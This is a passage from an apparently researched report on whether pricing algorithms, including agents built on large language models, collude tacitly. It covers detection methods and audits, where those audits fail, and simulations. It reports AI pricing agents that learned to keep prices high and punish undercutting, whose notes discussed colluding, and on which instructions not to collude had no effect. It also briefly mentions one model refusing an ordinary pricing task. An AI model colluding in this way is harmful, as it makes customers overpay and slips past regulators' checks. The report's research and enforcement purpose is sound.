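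Autonomous collusion also requires at least two learning programs in the same market. If 5% of firms used one, and each firm chose independently, both firms would use one in only 1 in 400 two-firm markets. The real share is probably higher, because firms in the same industry tend to buy new technology around the same time. Even so, probably few markets were exposed to this risk before about 2020.

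There has been even less time to notice collusion by pricing agents built on large language models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by 2024 researchers had published simulations in which such agents kept prices high. Surveys of general AI use don't measure how many firms let these agents set real prices. In a four-country survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers around the end of 2025, summarised in the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, 69% of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text. In the euro area, 70% of firms used AI in late 2025 but only 7% used it intensively, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. If two rivals started using language models to set prices in 2025, investigators have had a year or two to notice, and human cartels often last much longer than that before anyone catches them.

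### Why the usual sources of cartel cases fail

Authorities catch many cartels because a member confesses. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to report a cartel can escape its fine, as GB eye did in the British poster case. Nazzini and Henderson report that over 90% of EU cartel prosecutions between 1998 and 2017 came from leniency applications.

When two programs have learned to keep prices high, nobody has anything to confess, and the managers may not know what the programs are doing. A manager who suspected it would gain little by reporting it, since the firm probably faces no fine. Investigators who raided the firm's offices would find no messages between competitors. Customers who overpay have little reason to sue if they cannot point to an agreement, and an authority convinced that the programs were colluding would usually have no offence to charge.

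Even with confessions and seized e-mails, authorities miss most human cartels. Nazzini and Henderson cite the economist John Connor's estimate that authorities have caught between 10% and 30% of them since the Second World War.

Other economists have estimated a cartel's chance of being caught in any one year. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) put it at 13 to 17% at most, using American federal cases from 1961 to 1988. They calculated this from how long the discovered cartels had lasted, assuming that cartels form at random times and that each faces the same yearly risk of discovery. In *Cartels: The Probability of Getting Caught in the European Union*, Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008) applied the same method to European Commission cases and got about 13%.

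Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of colluding firms. The method comes from ecologists, who estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The fewer that do, the more fish the lake must hold. Ormosi treated firms that the authorities had caught more than once like marked fish that are caught again.

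All these economists used data on cartels that were caught. Cartels stable enough never to be found are missing from the average duration, which is why Bryant and Eckard treat their estimate of the chance of detection as a maximum. Ormosi's method has a similar weakness if some firms are much easier to catch than others. Leniency programs may make the sample even less typical, because the cartels that fall apart and confess are likely to be the weakest.

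At 13% a year, a human cartel has a 57% chance of being caught within six years. If nine in ten discoveries depend on leniency, and nothing replaces it, the yearly chance drops to 1.3% and the six-year chance to about 8%. The 8% figure is too low for human cartels, since American authorities caught many before modern leniency programmes existed. But they relied on witnesses and documents, which autonomous collusion doesn't produce, just as it doesn't produce leniency applicants. For a colluding pair of programs, 8% is therefore a generous estimate of the chance of an official finding, even before considering that the conduct is probably legal.

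### Price screens and tests for sudden changes

Without witnesses or documents, investigators have to start from prices. A price screen searches for patterns seen in past cartels. Cartel prices often vary little, because the members have to negotiate every change. Margins may jump for reasons that costs and demand can't explain. Prices may also fall suddenly and then return to their old level, as they would if the members had punished a cheat and then resumed colluding. Each pattern can have an innocent cause, so a positive result is only a reason to investigate further.

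Some of these signs are less reliable when programs set the prices. A program can change a price thousands of times at almost no cost, so colluding programs need not keep prices steady. Other patterns are ambiguous. Nazzini and Henderson describe a study of the Dutch and Belgian marketplace Bol.com in which the economists Wieting and Sapi saw some prices shoot up and then drift down, and suspected collusion. The economist Leon Musolff found similar cycles elsewhere and traced them to repricing software that sellers had set to raise prices when they fell too low, or overnight when few people were shopping. An investigator who sees only the prices could not easily tell a learned strategy from a fixed rule.

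Investigators may not see all the prices. When Wieting and Sapi checked Bol.com about every two hours, they recorded 28 price changes per product per day. When they checked a different set of products about every half hour, they recorded 292. The Greek and Armenian competition authorities have built systems that collect prices once a day. If one pricing program cut its price for an hour to punish another and then restored the old price, a daily record would usually not show the cut.

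Authorities can also train software to recognise collusion, but they need confirmed examples to train it on. In research on rigged bidding for public contracts, models trained and tested on Japanese data classified 93 to 97% of cases correctly. When the researchers trained models on Swiss data and tested them on Japanese data, or the reverse, one type of model classified only 58 to 62% correctly. More elaborate models reached 85 to 90% after the researchers adjusted for national differences. Nobody has a confirmed real case of autonomous collusion to use as training data, so an authority would have to train its software on human cartels or simulations and hope that the same patterns appear when algorithms collude on their own.

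A structural break test is used to find when a seller's behaviour changed. Suppose a shop's records show how many times it changed its prices each week for three years. The analyst splits the record at one week and measures how much better separate averages for the two parts fit the data than a single average. The analyst repeats this for every week and picks the week with the greatest improvement. If that improvement is larger than chance would normally produce after so many attempts, the analyst concludes that something changed at about that time.

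Economists inferred when German petrol stations had adopted pricing software by testing for changes in the stations' pricing behaviour. This method is useful where firms disclose nothing, but it shows only that behaviour changed and roughly when. The cause could be new software, a new manager or a new competitor. If a shop replaced a rule-based program with a learning one that changed prices just as often, a test on the number of price changes would probably miss the switch.

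### Reading and testing the code

An authority with the legal power to demand documents can examine the program itself. Australia's consumer and competition authority did this in a case against the hotel comparison site Trivago, which had advertised that it helped people find the best price. According to the OECD, the authority's data scientists obtained the source code and read it line by line. Experts for the two sides disagreed about which inputs influenced the ranking most, but they agreed that the most prominent offer was not the cheapest in about 66% of listings. Trivago was fined A$44.7 million.

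That case concerned one misleading claim by one company, and a simple percentage could settle it. Collusion is harder to find in code. A Q-learning program has no line of code for punishing a rival. Its strategy is stored in a table of numbers it has learned from experience, and those numbers may amount to collusion only in combination with the rival's. The OECD therefore expects current methods for explaining algorithms to work better on the conduct of a single firm than on collusion.

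Testing the program avoids some of this difficulty. An official can feed it a made-up price cut by the rival and see whether it punishes the cut and then returns to the high price, without having to interpret the numbers. This requires a copy of the program as it was when it set the prices, but a program that is still learning may have overwritten that version.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Another approach uses the seller's data rather than its code. In this work, economists and computer scientists use "regret" to mean the extra profit a seller could have made by pricing differently, given what its rivals actually charged.

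If both headphone shops charge €16 every week, each earns €36. Either could have earned €40.50 by charging €14.50, so each has a regret of €4.50 a week. If both charge €14, neither could have done better, so both have zero regret. The calculation deliberately ignores retaliation, because fear of retaliation stops a colluding shop from undercutting. A shop that passes up €4.50 week after week is therefore either colluding or bad at setting prices.

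In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) develop an audit based on this idea, which Hartline and Zhang had proposed with another colleague the year before. They distinguish two measures of regret. Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned throughout. For calibrated regret, also called swap regret, the auditor can replace each price separately, for instance by changing every €16 to €14.50 and leaving every €14 alone.

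Suppose both shops always charge the same price, €16 in half the weeks and €14 in the other half, so that each earns €34 on average. The best single price would have been €14.25, which gives a best-in-hindsight regret of about €2.13 a week. Replacing only the €16 prices gives a calibrated regret of €2.25.

The two figures are close here, but in some markets the choice of measure determines whether the audit works. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes a market in which two programs can keep prices arbitrarily far above the competitive level and still have no best-in-hindsight regret. Hartline and colleagues also show that one seller can steer certain programs of this kind into high prices that benefit both sellers. Calibrated regret is harder to evade. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that, in its model, prices become competitive if both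 sellers use programs whose calibrated regret shrinks to zero.

The auditor needs to know what the seller charged in each period, how much it sold, and how likely the program was to choose each of the other prices. If the program occasionally tries other prices, the auditor can estimate what they would have earned. The original audit required every possible price to have some chance of being chosen, so a seller that always charged €13.99 and never €14 could not pass. The 2025 version drops that requirement and passes a seller only if its regret is low under the worst-case assumption about the prices it never tried. The audit doesn't require source code, which *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) lists as an advantage of regulating prices this way.

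A pass means the seller's prices over the period were close to the most profitable ones it could have charged, given the market it faced. It doesn't certify the program, which might behave differently against another rival next year. A fail doesn't prove collusion, because a program that misjudges demand and charges €16 also has high regret.

The audit's weakest point is its estimate of the seller's costs. If a pair of headphones cost each shop €13 instead of €10, €16 would be the competitive price. An auditor who knows only that the cost is between €9 and €13 would have to pass two shops that are in fact charging the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Their Q-learning sellers failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow and accurate range of costs, but could pass when the range was far too wide. They conclude that authorities may have to investigate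 what costs are reasonable in the industry before relying on the result.

Theoretical work has found further limits. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests on one firm's data alone can miss some kinds of coordination, and that regret audits can miss them too under certain conditions. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that a broad class of programs cannot learn to respond well to each other without generating information that is valuable to them. This is a problem for laws that would ban every implicit exchange of information between pricing programs, because they would also catch programs that compete. The result doesn't undermine the regret audit, which the paper still recommends.

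### What a determined search could see

An official who has copies of two pricing programs can also run them as often as necessary to see what they would do if one undercut the other. Human conspirators can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a conversation between two sales directors.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, consider what an authority could learn by auditing pricing programs. Its access could range from past prices alone to all the code and training data. They study a case in between, in which the authority can query each program for the price it would charge after any given pair of prices but knows nothing about costs, demand or how the program learned.

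The authority can draw the answers as a map, with a point for each pair of prices and an arrow from it to the pair the programs would choose next. A game with three possible prices has nine points. If the programs compete in the simplest way, all nine arrows lead straight to the competitive pair. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's collusive examples, nearly every route back to the high price first passes through a low one, which is the punishment. The authority can recognise this bottleneck from the shape of the map without knowing which prices are high.

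They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 possible prices each. Three features of the maps, including the size of the bottleneck, had correlations of between 0.57 and 0.67 with how collusive the programs' profits were. These features are useful, but an authority that relied on them alone would still misjudge many pairs. The method also misses programs that punish forever. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 strategy pairs that looked competitive on these measures contained a high price protected by the threat of a permanent price war. A commercial program that tracks stock, season and dozens of rivals would also need a far larger map than the ones with nine and 225 points in these games.

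Investigators can learn a good deal from complete data, even without access to the pricing programs. In 2013 the body that monitors Alberta's wholesale electricity market raised concerns that firms were marking their supposedly anonymous bids so that rivals could recognise them. Researchers later trained software on the bids, and it correctly identified the firm behind a bid 86% of the time on average. After the warning the firms seemed to randomise their bids, but within three months the software's accuracy was back to 82%. People, rather than pricing programs, were probably behind these signals. The monitor could also see every bid, whereas economists studying online shops usually have only the data they can copy from a website.

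Autonomous collusion may be easier to find than a human cartel for an authority that has the right access and decides to look. But access raises the chance of detection only where an authority has used it, and no authority is known to have tested rival firms' learning programs against each other.

### A rough estimate

Most of the chance of detection so far must therefore come from economists who study prices from outside. In 2024 Nazzini and Henderson knew of only three main papers on how real pricing programs behave. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has studied a given colluding market with adequate data, a 50% chance that such a study would show that prices are too high, and a 20% chance that other economists would then agree that independent programs had learned to collude. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that the market has produced recognised evidence by now. The three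 inputs are guesses, so the table also gives results for a much lower and a much higher figure.

| Chance of detection per colluding market | 1 colluding market | 10 colluding markets | 100 colluding markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

The probability of detection thus depends heavily on how common collusion is. The lack of cases provides almost no evidence about whether a handful of markets are affected, but it is moderate evidence against hundreds being affected. The figures on the right are somewhat too high because they assume that each market offers an independent chance of detection. If economists cannot rule out a common supplier in one market, they will often be unable to do so in others.

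Given what is known about adoption, 10 to 25 colluding markets seems more plausible than hundreds, if there are any at all. If each has a 1% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is between 10% and 22%. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with a 40% belief in autonomous collusion should lower it only to between 34% and 38% when none has been detected.

Authorities would be much more likely to notice collusion if they had better access to the programs. If they tested the programs in every market where rivals use learning software, and the tests detected only three in ten cases of collusion, they would have a 97% chance of detecting at least one case among ten colluding markets.

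## How pricing algorithms come to charge high prices in simulations

The absence of evidence from real markets lowers an estimate of the risk only slightly, so the estimate depends mostly on how likely collusion seemed beforehand. According to *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), economists commonly thought that programs were unlikely to collude without explicit communication. Simulations have since given economists a reason to start with a higher estimate.

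Researchers build the simulated market themselves, so they know the sellers' costs and the competitive price, and they can look up what each program would do in any situation. An outsider studying a real market usually knows none of this.

### How a Q-learning program learns

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it may face and a column for each price it may charge. Each cell contains a Q-value, which estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best prices from then on. After every period the program corrects one cell. Calvano and colleagues, whose experiment comes next, use this formula:

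new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- *s* is the situation, such as the prices both shops charged last week.
- *a* is the price the program has just charged.
- π is the profit it earned that week.
- *s*′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value in that row of the table.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value of €1 of next week's profit in terms of this week's.
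- α, the learning rate, is the weight the program gives to what has just happened.

Take the headphone shops again, with δ at 0.95 and α at 0.15. Earning €36 every week for ever is then worth 36 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or €720. Suppose both shops charged €16 last week. Shop A's table shows 720 for charging €16 again and 730 for charging €14.50, so the program undercuts and earns €40.50. But shop B's program tends to respond to undercutting with low prices, so the highest Q-value in shop A's new situation is only 712. The program corrects the 730 as follows:

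0.85 × 730 + 0.15 × (40.50 + 0.95 × 712) = 620.50 + 107.54 ≈ 728

The estimate falls even though undercutting brought in more money that week than charging €16 would have. If the other figures stay the same, the estimate drops below 720 at the ninth attempt, and the program charges €16 from then on. It has learned that the weeks after an undercut are less profitable, without being given any rule about price wars.

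The program can learn this only if it sometimes charges a price that looks worse than the best one in its table. Researchers therefore make it pick a random price some of the time, which they call exploration.

Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, a single Q-learning program in an unchanging environment will find the best strategy. No general proof covers two programs that learn at the same time, because each keeps changing the market the other is learning about, so economists have to run the programs to find out how they behave.

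### The experiment by Calvano and colleagues

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment on which most later studies build. They used a standard model of demand in which seller *i*'s share of potential customers is:

e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ [1 + the sum of e^((2 − p)/0.25) over all sellers]

Here *p* is a seller's price, 2 is the quality of each product, and 0.25 reflects how different the products seem to customers. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1 to make. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47, and nearly everyone buys from one of them at that price. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, more than a quarter of potential customers buy nothing.

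Each program could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its memory held only the two prices from the previous period. Those two prices could combine in 15 × 15 = 225 ways, and the program could respond to each combination with any of the 15 prices, so its table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

At first the programs always chose at random. The probability of a random choice then fell according to e^(−βt), where *t* is the number of periods so far and β sets how fast the probability falls. In the main version β was 0.000004, so a program still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% after a million. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods in all. The economists ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of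 settings and tried 10,000 combinations of α and β.

They measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is the share of the extra profit from monopoly that the sellers captured:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

By this measure, the headphone shops have a profit gain of 75% when both charge €15. In the experiment, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of α and β, and 85% in the main version. The economists then changed the market one feature at a time.

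| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers (main version) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand rises and falls at random | 70–80% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

Some of the drop with three or four sellers comes from the test's design. A third seller increases the table to about 50,000 cells and a fourth to more than 750,000, but the programs explored no more than before. When the economists allowed more exploration, the profit gain with three sellers rose to nearly 75%. In early laboratory experiments, groups of three or more people rarely colluded without talking, though in some later ones groups of three or four did about as well as the programs.

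### Testing for punishment

High profits don't prove that the programs colluded in Harrington's sense, which requires a reward-punishment strategy. The programs might have failed to learn how to compete. In that case, as Assad and colleagues point out, a better program or a person could end the high prices by cutting the price slightly and taking most of the customers. A 2008 simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had given reason to suspect such a failure, because programs with no memory of past prices also restricted output, even though they could not punish rivals.

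Calvano and colleagues checked for this by removing conditions that collusion needs. When they removed the programs' memory, the profit gain was only slightly larger than rounding prices to the 15 allowed values could explain. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, so the programs gave little weight to future profit, the gain fell to 16%. The same programs therefore priced close to the competitive level when threats could not work.

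The economists also tested the threats directly. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both programs continue as usual. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78, and the other program responded in the next period by lowering its price about 13%, to 1.54. Both then raised their prices step by step, usually returning to the old level after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it reduced the total discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4% on average.

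The program that had been forced to cut its price also kept it low in the next period. Its rival had not yet reacted, so a program responding only to the rival's last price would have had no reason to do this. An article on VoxEU calls this a distinctive sign of genuine collusion. After a small forced cut, both programs went on to charge even less than the forced price, which makes sense as a punishment but would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their usual level.

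The punishments were mild, and prices stayed above the competitive level throughout. The programs never learned to punish forever, probably because they were still experimenting while they learned. If they had, a random low price would have started a price war that never ended and hurt both programs' profits.

The two programs' strategies were the best possible responses to each other, at the prices they had settled on, in only about half the sessions. But the programs that fell short lost very little, and the average loss across all sessions was 0.2% of profit. Someone who copied the market and brought in a cleverer program would have gained little by exploiting them. These sessions are the strongest evidence so far that simple programs can learn tacit collusion, because the economists could check the threat as well as the price.

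### When sellers take turns

In that experiment, both programs set their prices at the same time. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, thought this unlikely in practice and had two Q-learning programs take turns instead. Each price then lasts for two periods, so a program's update includes the profits before and after the rival moves, plus the best Q-value from then on. Each program bases its price only on the rival's current price, not its own.

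In Klein's simulation, the products are identical and cost nothing to make, so the cheaper seller gets all the customers. If that seller charges *p*, a share 1 − *p* of customers buy. The monopoly price is 0.5, and two sellers who share the market at that price earn 0.125 each per period.

In this market competition does not lead to a steady low price. The sellers undercut each other one step at a time until somebody gives up and raises the price again. With seven possible prices from 0 to 1, Klein's competitive benchmark looks like this:

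| Period | Who moves | Seller A's price | Seller B's price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A raises its price | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B undercuts | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | A undercuts | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 4 | B undercuts | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 5 | A undercuts | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

In the sixth period, B raises its price to 0.67 and the cycle starts again with the roles reversed. Over the cycle, each seller earns an average of 0.061 per period, about half the monopoly profit.

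Klein found that when the programs had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a collusive outcome that they protected with punishments. As the number of prices grew, they increasingly ended up in price cycles, with average prices still above the competitive benchmark. These cycles are weaker evidence of collusion. They were generally not equilibria, because at least one program could have earned more by changing its strategy. Such a cycle in real prices would not prove collusion either, because competition also produces cycles in this setting.

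Klein's result still makes the earlier one more convincing. He changed the timing, the demand and what the programs remembered, and the programs again learned reward-punishment strategies. They learned them whether or not sellers took turns, which addresses sceptics' complaint that older simulations relied on turn-taking.

### Language models as sellers

A Q-learning program has to learn about its market from scratch, but a large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about business and can set a sensible price almost at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the monopoly price when tested as a market's sole seller. Another, Claude 2.1, refused to set prices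 in two of its three runs.

In each period, an agent received its cost, a price above which nobody would buy, notes it had written to itself, and a record of up to 100 past periods showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. Nobody told it how demand worked or that its competitor was a program. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

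The economists tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs of 300 periods each. One version repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. With the reminder about lower prices, prices averaged 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the profit gain was about 55%. With the other wording, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. Agents given that wording still answered, in all 20 tests, that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on.

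Another experiment shows that the effect of instructions is hard to predict. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should find it harder to collude. But when the economists told agents that early profit was preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. Mentioning the future at all may have drawn the agents' attention to it, since their notes discussed price wars 1.7 times as often.

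To test whether such notes affected prices, the economists went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. They show that fear of a price war helps keep prices up, but they leave much of the increase unexplained.

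The evidence of punishment is also weaker than for Q-learning. Fish and colleagues measured it from ordinary price movements. In the runs with higher prices, an agent whose rival had charged 0.10 less tended to charge about 0.01 less in the next period. In the other runs the response was about 0.002. The direction fits a reward-punishment strategy, but such small responses would hardly deter a seller from undercutting. Fish and colleagues define "algorithmic collusion" broadly, as high prices that nobody designed the programs to produce. Their results clearly meet that definition, but it is less clear that they meet Harrington's.

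In February 2026 the economists repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The agents still charged more than the competitive price, with an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 43%.

### Markets with different models

In almost all of these experiments, the sellers used the same program. Real competitors may buy from different suppliers, and a rival running a different program might be harder to predict. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and four inexpensive models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model called Flash. Lee turned each model's reasoning off or set it to the minimum. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods each, and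 measured results over the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs with stable prices (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
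| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The choice of model clearly matters, but it is less certain that mixing models does. Mixed markets had an average profit gain of 31%, compared with 40% for single-model markets, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model came close to competitive pricing on average, though three of its 20 runs ended near the monopoly profit. After Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures, no individual effect of mixing is statistically significant at the 5% level.

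The four GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because their prices were too high. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 runs with Gemini alone, they all stayed there and also earned less than half the competitive profit. By Lee's demand formula, one seller that cut its price to 1.75 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period. The agents' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. Customers were overpaying, but the sellers were making a mistake that a slightly better program would correct.

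Even when high prices were profitable, Gemini and Claude agents seldom lowered their prices in response to undercutting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents did so after only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude agents after 18%. DeepSeek agents benefited from this in mixed markets, where they tended to charge slightly less than the others and earned the most. Gemini agents kept their prices high and earned less than both Claude and DeepSeek agents. Lee compares this to price leadership, where one firm holds a high price and its followers get more of the sales.

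The agents' notes would interest an investigator because they are much easier to read than a table of Q-values. Words such as "collude" or "collusion" appeared in 21 to 34% of the entries by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and in almost none of GPT's. Lee warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

Agents have colluded in other experiments too. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them without being instructed to. Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. An outside enforcement mechanism reduced the collusion, but instructions not to collude did not. In 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let its agents communicate, and according to Fish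 and colleagues, the agents used this to collude. Because that collusion was explicit, it is not evidence that agents would collude without communicating.

### What is possible and how often it happens

Kühn, Tadelis and other sceptics had doubted that pricing programs could settle on one high price without communicating. In a simulated market with a few sellers who could see each other's prices and cared about future profit, Q-learning programs settled on such a price and punished deviations from it. This simulation is enough to disprove the claim that autonomous collusion requires communication.

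The same experiment cannot show how common such collusion is. Calvano and colleagues report that undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, but those cases are repeated runs of one invented market with different random choices, not a sample of real markets. Suppose rivals use learning programs in 200 real markets. If all 200 are enough like the simulated one, prices will be too high in nearly all of them. If only one in 20 is, prices will be too high in about ten. The simulation would have given the same results in either case.

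Researchers also choose conditions under which collusion could emerge. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of the Q-learning results, objects that the competitors all commit to the same program with the same settings and start it at the same moment. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit cartel agreement, and concludes that the threat from autonomous collusion "remains to be seen". Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still hard to assess. Neither they nor the critique claims to know how often it happens.

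Comparisons between simulations are more useful for deciding which markets to investigate first. Q-learning programs colluded less when there were more sellers and when a competitor kept entering and leaving. An authority with time to examine only a few markets could reasonably start with those where two or three established firms use learning programs.

In the Bayes' rule calculation, the simulations affect the initial estimate. Someone who put the risk near zero because they thought collusion required communication should now raise that estimate. How far depends on how closely real markets resemble the simulated ones, which they can't learn from more runs of the same simulation.

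## Whether the simulated results carry over to real markets

Critics of the simulations argue that real rivals would have no way to settle on a common price, that learning takes too long, that collusion breaks down when a program faces an unfamiliar rival, and that few firms use the kind of program economists usually study. A newer dispute is whether the simulated programs colluded at all.

### Settling on one price

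Kühn and Tadelis objected that repeated competition allows many collusive outcomes, so firms have to settle on one. The headphone shops could both charge €14.50, €15 or €16, and with the right threats neither would gain by changing its price. Managers can agree on one of these prices by talking, which programs can't do.

In the simulations, the pricing programs reached a collusive outcome by trial and error, each adjusting to the other until neither changed. This shows that two programs can learn to collude if they train together for long enough with the same settings, but in a real market each firm chooses its own settings.

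*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of settings as a game between two firms. Each firm decides how fast its Q-learning program learns, how often it tries random prices and how much it values future profit. Each setting has ten possible values, so each firm chooses among 1,000 versions of the program, which makes a million combinations for the two firms. The researchers ran each combination 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time, and looked for combinations in which neither firm could earn more by changing its own settings.

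Carissimo and colleagues found only one combination of pricing-algorithm settings in which neither firm could gain by changing its own settings, and prices there were just slightly above the competitive level. In the highly collusive combinations, the two firms had different settings and at least one could have gained by changing. The researchers conclude that strong collusion requires firms to choose their settings jointly, which they regard as explicit collusion.

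Their programs had little time to learn, however, and every unprofitable experiment counted against them. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, let firms start with programs that had already been trained. Each firm chose a type of trained program and how quickly it would keep adapting. When the firms had equal costs, every family of programs tested, including Q-learning and language models, had at least one stable combination of choices that led to collusive prices. Collusion between Q-learning programs weakened when they interacted for fewer rounds, and weakened a great deal when the firms' costs differed. Calvano and colleagues had found strong collusion despite unequal costs, but had given both sellers the same settings.

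The coordination objection therefore justifies lowering the initial estimate for markets where firms have different costs and choose their software independently, but not back to near zero, because some of the collusive outcomes survive when each firm acts in its own interest.

### How long learning takes

Q-learning programs need about a million periods to settle on high prices. A firm can't make the periods as short as it likes, because customers need time to respond to each price before the program can measure the resulting profit.

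Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same simulated market. A Q-learning program treats €15.90 and €16 as unrelated options and has to try each many times. Frick's programs use neural networks, so a result at one price also changes their estimates for nearby prices. They can also experiment more in situations where they have learned less. Some reached a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods.

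The faster programs colluded less, with an average profit gain of about 30% over 100 runs, compared with 85% for Q-learning. In 36% of Frick's tests, a program that undercut its rival for one period at the end of the run lost money or gained nothing. That doesn't prove that the rival had learned to punish undercutting, since the same was true in 41% of tests after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. But in the runs where undercutting brought no gain at the end, the rival did respond with a low price, and both programs then gradually raised their prices again.

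Frick also mentions proximal policy optimisation, a method that reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods. Programs using it charged high prices whatever their rival did.

| Periods needed | One price a day | One an hour | One every 15 minutes | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (Q-learning) | 2,700 years | 114 years | 29 years | 1.9 years |
| 50,000 (soft actor-critic) | 137 years | 5.7 years | 1.4 years | 5 weeks |
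| 5,000 (proximal policy optimisation) | 14 years | 7 months | 7 weeks | 3.5 days |

If prices are set once an hour, Q-learning is far too slow to matter. Soft actor-critic would take nearly six years, while Frick notes that margins at German petrol stations rose over a couple of years. Language-model agents are much faster. Those tested by Fish and colleagues charged high prices in runs of 300 periods, which is less than two weeks at an hourly rate.

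A firm can also train its program in advance, as Klein suggested. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, write that firms do this in practice. A million periods of training then requires only computer time.

Another way to speed up learning is to have programs work out what every possible price would have earned in each period, not only the price they charged. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave programs enough economic theory to do this. According to Frick, the programs learned much faster, but prices typically fell to the competitive level.

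Ordinary Q-learning programs take so long to learn that they are very unlikely to have taught themselves to collude while selling to real customers. Learning time is a weaker reason to doubt collusion by programs that use newer methods in markets where prices change many times a day, and it is no reason to doubt collusion by programs trained in advance.

### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

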